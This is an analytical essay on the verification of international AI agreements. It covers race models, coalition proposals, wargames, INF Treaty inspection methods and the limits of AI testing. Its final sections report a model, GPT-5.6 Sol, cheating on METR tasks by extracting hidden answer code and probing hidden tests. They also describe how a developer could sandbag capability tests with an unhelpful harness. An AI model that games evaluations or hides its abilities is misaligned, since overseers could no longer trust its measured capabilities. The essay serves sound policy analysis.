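Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The state does better by holding back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But the result depends on what a lone winner gets. If it got 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back.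 If it got 12, no amount of trust would be enough, because the state would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is worth more whatever the rival does.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a race would end badly even for the winner. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, exactly one of which develops AGI. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk of haste, both are likely to hurry. If the risk is greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a more pessimistic model, in which the United States and China sabotage each other in a single round of play, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. The results of such models depend on payoffs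 that nobody has been able to measure.

A government could also recognise the danger and race anyway. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would be just as bad for the United States as losing control. It therefore decides to build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

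### Including or excluding China

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global project led by the United Nations. It thinks a coalition would be more feasible, involve fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, and carry less risk of deadlock in the Security Council. It acknowledges that a coalition is less likely to include China, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict.

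Some parts of the plan would add to that danger. The coalition would seek at least a short monopoly on AGI and might fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. It wants a lead large enough to let it slow down or pause when the technology becomes dangerous. But Beijing couldn't be sure the partners would use the lead that way, and would see the large, sudden shift in power that bargaining theory associates with preventive war. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, but assumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder.

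MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) proposes that the United States and China jointly stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. It models this on wartime alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. MIRI argues that Washington and Beijing would also cooperate if they saw superintelligence as a threat on that scale.

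In the scenario MIRI considers plausible, one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everybody, and the other is unsure enough to pause. Some other governments and large companies would still want to build it and couldn't be deterred, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to succeed. A coalition that included China might therefore carry out preventive sabotage rather than be the target of it.

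MIRI concedes that people could object that the threat isn't clear, external or possible to defeat. This objection seriously weakens the comparison, because Athens and Sparta could see the Persian army, while governments still disagree about whether superintelligence would be a catastrophe or a prize. Wartime coalitions also tend to break up once the enemy is beaten, and MIRI's halt might have to last for decades.

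### Three possible programmes

The table applies these arguments to three kinds of programme. Many of the entries are inferences, because most of the sources are about a contest between the United States and China.

| Programme | Likely rivals | Predicted response | Could the United States be a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led, without China | China and Russia | Counter-build-up, theft, perhaps covert sabotage | No, but its partners may fear it |
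| Middle powers only | The United States, later perhaps China | Pressure over chips, or an offer to join | Yes |
| Including both the United States and China | Excluded states such as Russia | Requests to join, theft | Only if it left |

The sabotage argument applies best to a US-led programme, because it could plausibly produce a decisive lead. China would have reason to speed up its own work, steal the programme's research and prepare to interfere with it. Russia has fewer options. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models. The harm a war would do makes this unlikely, but Russia would have less reason than China to wait and try to catch up.

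A programme run by middle powers would probably worry the United States more than China at first, because Washington could lose customers and influence over its allies. Forethought imagines democracies other than the United States building an "Airbus for AGI", partly to gain leverage over Washington. Those democracies could threaten to cut corners and race faster, or to sell model weights to China. If the American government took these threats seriously, it would be a rival to the programme while remaining a military ally of its members.

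Wildeford and Delaney observe that many of the reasons for sabotage would still apply if the United States were no longer ahead. But the United States would have little need to sabotage a partnership that relied on American chips, because it could refuse to sell them. If the partners found other suppliers and approached a recursion, the United States might respond more harshly, because it would also be in danger if they lost control.

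If the United States and China both took part, the two states most able to sabotage the programme would be inside it, and their combined strength would leave outsiders with little hope of keeping up. But each would still worry that the other was training models secretly or would leave with the results. A programme that joined China with middle powers but excluded the United States would be much more contentious. The United States would then be the obvious rival, and it could tighten the export controls it already has.

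### Evidence from wargames

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete to develop "radically transformative AI" while gathering researchers, computing power and data. A game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

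Races often divided the players into national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Katzke and Futerman cite this result to support their own argument. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Players sometimes agreed to slow down, but they struggled to establish trust and often deceived each other. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it.

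Teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, which fits the sabotage argument less well. If real competitors did the same, none would have the decisive lead that is supposed to justify an attack.

MIRI describes a calmer pattern in two exercises, one that it calls Superintelligence Rising, which is apparently the same game, and another based on the AI 2027 scenario. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides but didn't stop either. MIRI calls this "a limited sample".

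RAND has tested how Americans might respond to a foreign programme. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI itself and asked for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on what they thought AGI was and how much time they had. If real officials were as divided, the American response to a joint programme would depend a good deal on who was in office.

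All of this is weak evidence of what governments would do. Intelligence Rising begins with conditions that resemble a race, so it can't show whether states would choose to race. It is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and that aim may influence both the scenarios and the players. The findings come from the recollections of the three lead facilitators, who are among the paper's authors, although an independent specialist led the process of collecting them. The facilitators describe what "often" happened without giving a count. The 43 games are also not independent trials, because the same few people ran them under largely the same rules.

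The players also don't have to persuade generals, answer to voters or live with the result of an attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even US citizens had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, which is a reason to be cautious about anyone's portrayal of the Chinese leadership. The teams also represented separate governments and companies, so the games provide little evidence of how a programme with voting rules and vetoes would behave, or how rivals would treat it.

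Wargames can still reveal moves that planners have overlooked. The frequent theft in Intelligence Rising, for instance, is a reason not to assume that a joint programme could keep its lead. But a military attack in many games doesn't mean that one is likely in the real world.

### Would shared benefits reduce hostility?

Forethought proposes rewarding non-members that stop training frontier models. It expects countries that gain from the project to be less inclined to steal its weights, race against it or threaten it, but it has not tested this.

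The model by Abraham and colleagues helps to show why the idea might work. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff *A* and the other country receives *B*. Suppose that hurrying raises a country's chance of being first by *q*. It then gains *q*(*A* − *B*) on average, which it must weigh against the added risk. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *q* is one quarter, hurrying is worth 20. If the winner shared enough to change the payoffs to 80 and 40, hurrying would be worth only 10. A country that valued the added risk at 15 would hurry in the first case but not in the second. (These figures are illustrative.)

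The offer would have to be worth more to a rival than what it gives up. Forethought's proposal would reserve 10 per cent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half according to population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would receive roughly 0.9 per cent of the equity if every country qualified. It could buy more by joining, but it would then have to follow the rules of an organisation dominated by the United States.

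A country with no prospect of training frontier models might gladly accept the offer, but China would have little reason to give up its chance to catch up in exchange for less than 1 per cent of the equity. The threat of losing AI-related trade might influence Chinese leaders more than the dividend.

Money also does little to reassure a government that fears for its survival. If Chinese leaders thought that AI could disable their nuclear forces, they would first want protection for those forces. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that agreements protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments were critical to success. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if such an agreement protected Western states. This is only a change of opinion among the people running the games, but it suggests that assurances about independence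 may matter more than income. Forethought's promise to respect sovereignty is meant as such an assurance, but it is subject to the commitment problem.

Two proposals from RAND researchers address the fear more directly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, emphasise resilience, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state confident that it can survive a rival's head start has less reason to attack. Partners who wanted to calm China might therefore have to tolerate China's efforts to protect its nuclear forces and computer networks against AI, even though this would reduce the advantage they hoped to gain.

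## How is a missile deployment verified?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 had the most detailed verification rules of any nuclear arms treaty until then. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the list in person, and each government used its satellites to look for anything missing from it. Much of the inspectors' work required only scales and a tape measure, because the two sides had agreed beforehand on what counted as a banned missile.

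### Agreed definitions

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles on ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) explains. The treaty text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, names the existing types, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20.

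A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance over which its owner had tested it. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Once a side had tested or deployed one missile of a type as a weapon, all missiles of that type counted. If a side stored a missile in pieces, the longest stage (one of the rocket sections that fire in turn) counted as a whole missile. An SS-20's sealed launch canister also counted as a missile unless the Soviet Union could show that it was empty.

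Under these rules, inspectors did not have to find out what each missile could really do. An SS-20 counted as carrying three warheads, however many it actually carried. A missile might have been able to fly farther than its owner had tested it, but an army would be taking a risk by relying on an untested range. Each side could also track the other's test flights by radar (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

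### Declarations of numbers and places

The two governments exchanged data when they signed the treaty and updated it on 1 June 1988, the day it came into force. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, wrote the official history of the American inspection agency, and the Federation of American Scientists has put it online chapter by chapter. It gives these totals for June 1988:

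| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers | 289 | 825 |
| Sites | 31 | 130 |

The Soviet total was 94 missiles higher than in the data for November 1987, so inspectors needed the update before they could start counting.

The American list recorded 40 Pershing IIs, including four spares, at Schwäbisch Gmünd in West Germany, and the Soviet list recorded nine SS-20s at Postavy, in what is now Belarus. Both lists gave the sites' coordinates to the second of latitude and longitude, and the length, diameter and weight of each missile's stages.

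The two sides updated the data every six months. They had to report each missile movement within 48 hours of its end, and no journey could last more than 25 days. Missiles were allowed only in declared areas, at declared sites or on such a journey. An SS-20 parked in an undeclared forest would therefore have violated the treaty even if the total number of missiles was correct.

### Satellites

Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaty calls "national technical means", and not to hide missiles from them. The ban on hiding missiles did not apply to ordinary training or to shelters that protected equipment from the weather.

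Satellite cameras can't see through roofs, so for up to three years each side could ask the other, six times a year, to uncover a base for longer-range mobile missiles, which the treaty did not ban. Within six hours of the request, the host had to open the roofs of the launcher garages and bring the missiles into the open. It had to leave them there until 12 hours after the request. This helped the United States check that no banned SS-20s were hidden at bases for the permitted Soviet SS-25.

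### Baseline and short-notice inspections

Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, American teams visited all 130 Soviet sites and Soviet teams visited all 31 American sites. In these baseline inspections, they counted the missiles and launchers and compared the totals with the declarations. Later inspections depended on these counts because inspectors needed a reliable starting figure to judge any change.

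After that, each side had a yearly quota of short-notice inspections. A team of ten flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, the host had nine hours to get the team there. The team could stay for 24 hours, guard the exits, and search any vehicle or room large enough to hold a banned item. It could not search smaller spaces. This limit protected other military secrets without making it much easier to hide a missile.

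The quota was 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Both countries used all 60 of their inspections in the first three years. The Federation of American Scientists gives a later total of 452 American inspections, counting every kind except the permanent monitoring at a factory.

The team leader and a member of the host's escort signed each report, which recorded what the team had counted and measured. Officials in Washington and Moscow then used these reports and their own intelligence to judge whether the other side was complying.

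Some of the sites were in other countries, such as West Germany, Britain and East Germany. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspections there needed the host country's consent, and that West Germany and several Warsaw Pact states later destroyed missiles of their own outside the treaty's verification system. Partners in a jointly governed programme could leave similar gaps in verification if only some of them signed an agreement with a rival.

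### What a sample of sites can reveal

After the baseline inspections, neither side could visit every site every year. Suppose that a state declares 100 sites, 5 of which hold banned items, and that inspectors choose 20 sites at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32.

The first fraction is the chance that one bad site is among the 80 unvisited sites. The second is the chance that another bad site is also among them, and so on. Inspectors therefore have about a 68 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five.

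Inspecting 40 sites would raise the chance to about 93 per cent. If only one site held banned items, 20 inspections would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching it. The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise banned items. If they missed them on one visit in five, the original 68 per cent would fall to about 59.

Governments can also base the number of inspections on the chance they want of catching a violation and the chance they will accept of making a false accusation. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, a study for a later treaty on conventional forces in Europe, took this approach. INF inspectors could improve their chance of catching a violation by choosing sites that intelligence had made them suspicious of. Their hosts had a few hours to move things, but it is difficult to move a missile weighing many tonnes without being seen.

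These odds apply only to the 100 sites on the list. If the five sites with banned items were not on it, inspectors could visit all 100 and find nothing. Baker describes this happening under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose original inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite being inspected.

The INF inspectors were also limited to declared sites. General Roland Lajoie, who headed the American inspection agency, said in September 1988 that "it's not an anytime/anywhere regime", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure*. To find a secret base, the United States would have needed satellites, spies or a defector.

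### Monitoring at the factory gates

A state could also have replaced its destroyed missiles with new ones. The risk was greatest at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant that had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s. The SS-25 could fly 10,500 kilometres, so the treaty did not cover it.

Recent writing about AI has exaggerated how alike the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls them "externally identical", while Help Net Security's news report on the paper, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, says they had "an identical first stage". The INF Treaty's wording for such stages is "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with", and the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* also describes the first stages, canisters and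 railcars as similar. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long respectively. Once inspectors could see inside a canister, they could tell the missiles apart by measuring them.

Up to 30 Americans lived beside the Votkinsk plant and watched its exits day and night. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. Any load large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 had to leave by one gate, where the Americans could weigh, measure and X-ray it. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year. The treaty allowed this monitoring for up to 13 years, as long as the Soviet Union kept assembling similar missiles.

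The United States made no missile of this kind, but to reciprocate, it let Soviet inspectors watch a plant in Magna, Utah, that had produced motors for the Pershing II.

The Federation of American Scientists describes a serious dispute over the X-ray equipment. On 1 March 1990 Soviet officials, who had not yet accepted that the system was ready for use, would not let the Americans scan a railcar. The Americans watched the railcar until 9 March, when the officials removed it. Two more missiles left the plant unscanned that day, though inspectors checked their railcars by hand and the Soviets opened the first canister for them. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and scanning was under way by the end of the month. The right to use a machine had been in the treaty for more than two years, but the two sides still had to agree on exactly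 how to use it.

### Counting warheads by their neutrons

The Soviet Union also planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, where an SS-20 might be hidden inside an SS-25 canister. Inspectors could not X-ray every missile in the field, but they could use the fact that the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

The plutonium in a nuclear warhead gives off fast neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, so a detector outside should register a different pattern for three warheads than for one. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, designed the detectors in the late 1980s, and later treaties used them as well, according to the laboratory's publication, Sandia Lab News. An equipment list agreed by the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission for one of those treaties describes detectors that contain helium-3, which readily absorbs slow neutrons. A layer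 of polyethylene slows the fast neutrons first. Each count took about 150 seconds.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team took readings at two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s. Its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. At a converted base, inspectors measured each canister from outside and compared the result with the benchmark. If the two differed by no more than 50 per cent, the missile passed. Otherwise the host had to open the canister.

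Suppose the benchmark for an SS-25 was 100 neutrons in a given time. A missile would pass with a reading from 50 to 150, while three similar warheads would give about 300. Warheads of different designs give off different numbers of neutrons, but the example shows why such a rough test could work. An SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have passed, which may be one reason inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings were.

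The method revealed little about the warheads themselves, but according to the Sandia paper *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, it was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear parts.

### Witnessed destruction

Each side had to announce the destruction of its missiles 30 days in advance. Inspectors checked the number and type of missiles against the announcement, then watched them being destroyed. The Soviet Union blew up missiles at two sites, while the United States fixed rocket motors in place and burned them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s with American inspectors present, the Federation of American Scientists records.

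By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 declared missiles. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that they could adapt the warheads for weapons the treaty did not cover.

Before the first inspection, Graybeal and Krepon (1988), two American arms control specialists, argued that people were greatly overestimating the value of on-site inspection. Baker, however, finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty or of its successors for long-range weapons, although a violation that nobody detected would not be in the record.

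The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, after which the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017) reports that American officials accused Russia of violating the treaty since at least 2014. The treaty ended in 2019.

### How strict was the INF Treaty compared with others?

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores verification in 31 arms control agreements, using a database at Uppsala University. Each agreement receives a score from 0 to 100 based on six features. The number of verification methods and the depth of inspectors' access have the highest weights, at 2.0 each. Whether inspections happen automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover have weights of 1.5 each. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for satellites have lower weights.

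| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

On average, agreements about high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher than those about low-risk ones. But danger explains the scores poorly in several cases, most obviously the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers extremely dangerous weapons and has no agreed verification system. Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains more. The United States and the Soviet Union could each insist on strict inspections of the other, and had reason to. Agreements among many countries tended to have weaker verification even when the weapons were just as dangerous.

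The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The study came out of a two-day research event, its authors chose the weights, and none of the six features measures political symmetry. The Iran deal also fits the explanation badly, because it came fourth even though Iran accepted inspections that it could not demand of the other parties. A high score indicates strict rules, but a government may still break them.

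### What the inspectors could not learn

Inspectors could establish that nine missiles were at a base, or that a canister held an SS-25, but not what Soviet leaders intended to do with the missiles the treaty allowed them to keep, or whether a later government would stay in the treaty. The neutron readings helped inspectors tell one warhead from three without showing how a warhead worked or how powerful it was.

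The inspectors also did not test how well the missiles would have performed in a war, including how accurate they were and how many would have failed to launch. The treaty assigned each type a range and a number of warheads. The two governments could leave accuracy and reliability untested because they were getting rid of the missiles, and an SS-20 that inspectors had watched being blown up was no longer a threat.

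## Why is AI capability harder to verify?

INF inspectors never had to test how well a missile would perform, but an AI agreement would probably leave many models in use, so their performance would matter a great deal. A model's performance depends partly on how people set it up, and it can change after an inspection. Governments could limit training compute instead, but developers need less compute every year to reach the same result.

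### A missile and a model compared

| | Missile | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A separate object that inspectors can measure | A file that can run as thousands of copies at once |
| Location | A declared site or a reported journey | Any computer with enough storage |
| Copying | Requires a factory | Requires a disk or a network connection |
| Rate of change | Years of design and test flights | An update can take effect the same day |
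| Civilian use | None, though space rockets use similar technology | Most use is civilian |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |

Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed, but watching an engineer delete a model's weights shows them only that one copy is gone. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Meta tried to limit access to its language model LLaMA, which then leaked on the message board 4chan. They add that open-source equivalents of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months. A government that agreed to give up a model could not recall leaked copies or open-source equivalents.

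A state could also pass an inspection and then change its software, which Lamberth and Scharre point out is far quicker than building another missile. A replacement SS-20 would have had to go past American inspectors as it left the Votkinsk plant, but there is no equivalent place to watch for a software update. Developers can also adapt a finished model to a new purpose without repeating the expensive initial training. Even an accurate test result may therefore describe a version that is no longer in use.

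Diplomats work much more slowly than this. The INF negotiations lasted from 1981 to 1987. A negotiation of the same length that began in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, would still have more than two years to run.

The superpowers owned the INF missiles, so they could declare them from their own records. But private companies are leading AI development, as Fujimoto and Benz note, and a government may not know what its own companies have trained. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the American defence think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, gives an example. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Independent reviewers had reported checking only about 198 of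 them. If the United States had declared its cyber weapons a month earlier, it might well have left this model out.

Fujimoto and Benz also contrast the large infrastructure behind nuclear weapons with AI advances made in small laboratories and computing clusters. Their description fits some AI research well, but not the training of frontier models. The *Blueprint* estimates that the leading cluster for such training cost about $3 billion in 2025.

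A neutron count or the length of a rocket stage is a physical quantity that trained experts from both sides can check against an agreed standard. Researchers have no comparable way to detect in advance that a model will cause harm. Some are trying to work out how a model reaches its answers by studying its internal calculations, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

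Nuclear inspectors faced some of the same difficulties. Baker observes that they dealt with equipment that had legitimate uses, and with facilities that contained secrets even when the owner was obeying the rules. But they never had to catch a violation by examining software or the use of computer chips, and there were few enough sites to keep inspections affordable. Baker thinks it is unclear whether AI will have so few sites.

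*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in eight respects and finds AI the hardest to control in every one. It says that nuclear materials and chemical facilities can be observed but AI, being software, cannot, and concludes that nobody could verify a ban on military AI that permitted civilian AI. Its description of AI fits a finished model on a disk, but overlooks the power stations, cooling equipment and thousands of chips that a developer needs to train a frontier model.

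### Distinguishability and integration

Inspectors have to be able to see a technology and also know what it is for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses two variables from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

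| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles in silos: states can check from a distance | Warships: states can rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Uranium enrichment: inspectors need close access but learn little else | Biotechnology: inspectors need close access and may learn too much |

An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, and a satellite photograph won't show which. States still let inspectors in, partly because inspectors learn very little about their tanks or aircraft from touring the plant. Biotechnology is harder to verify. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a building full of valuable commercial processes. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate, although disputes over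 export controls and defensive research also contributed.

Long-range rockets show that a technology's military uses can become easier to distinguish from its other uses. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. Washington could now distinguish the two from overhead and stopped asking for inspections.

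By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also approach one to disable it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove this without revealing too much, and the talks failed.

The military and civilian uses of a finished AI model are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), and the technology is widely used in both sectors (high integration). Wan, Tefera and colleagues note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that an army could repurpose a logistics or surveillance model to choose targets. Military contractors are already working with the companies that sell frontier models to civilians, so military and civilian AI are unlikely to separate soon in the way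 that military and civilian rockets did.

The computers used for training are a less extreme case. Daley places large clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. They are easy to spot and depend on a few suppliers, but the same cluster may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme.

An agreement could avoid part of this difficulty by treating civilian and military use alike, as the INF Treaty did with conventional and nuclear missiles. Lamberth and Scharre similarly suggest that states could ban all armed drones below a certain size, rather than only "smart" ones, which look much like "dumb" ones. A limit on every large training run, whatever its purpose, would work the same way. But it would also restrict research into medicines and ordinary software, and inspectors would still be entering buildings full of unrelated secrets.

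States sometimes sign agreements they cannot check. Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. An unverified agreement on AI would therefore not be unusual, but it would do little to reassure a rival that feared a sudden, decisive lead.

### Why a test shows only a minimum

Governments could try to avoid these complications by testing the models directly. But a fair test gives only a lower bound on capability, because a model that fails a problem might have solved it with clearer instructions, better tools or more time. Testers try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, but they can't be certain that they have done enough of it.

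The INF Treaty's ranges for new ballistic missiles were also lower bounds, because they came from test flights. But the other side could track those flights by radar, whereas an AI developer can test a new way of running its model a thousand times without any foreign government noticing.

A result from September 2026 shows how much the method of testing can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, published on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and decides what the model can see and remember.)

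The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. Getting the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move:

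| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An inspector who used the standard harness at low reasoning effort would have reported a score of 17.5 per cent for a model that could reach 99.9 per cent. Raising the effort slightly wouldn't necessarily have revealed the mistake, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. With OpenAI's features, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score.

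ARC Prize has good reasons to keep both harnesses. The standard one tests every developer's models the same way, which makes comparisons fair, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A government worried about a rival's model would want to know its score with those features, but could easily get only its score on the standard harness.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make progress look faster than it was. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large rise, but a government that made the same mistake about a rival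 would be more alarmed than the evidence justified.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the text it produced to a sixth.

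OpenAI wanted a high score and knew which settings its models were built to use. Under an agreement that limited capability, a developer would want a low score, and it could give inspectors the model with an unhelpful harness without mentioning a better one. The developer's staff would know the most about how to elicit the model's abilities, but they would have little reason to help the inspectors.

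### Scoring a model that cheats

A test score is not even a reliable lower bound on a model's capability if the model gets its answers by cheating. In June 2026 the research organisation METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate, not how long the model can keep running.

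METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. The result depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

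| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which partly explains why the middle interval is so wide.

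Suppose two states had agreed to ban models with a time horizon above 100 hours. They could use the same test records and reach opposite conclusions about whether Sol complied. Sol would comply under METR's usual method, but would violate the agreement if cheating counted as success. If the states excluded the attempts in which Sol cheated, the best estimate would be below the limit, but the true value could easily be above it.

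It is also not obvious which method they should choose. A company that wants a model that programs reliably should count cheating as failure, but a government worried about cyberattacks might care more that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in the test environment. The agreement would have to specify which ability it was meant to limit, and that would determine whether cheating counted as success or failure.

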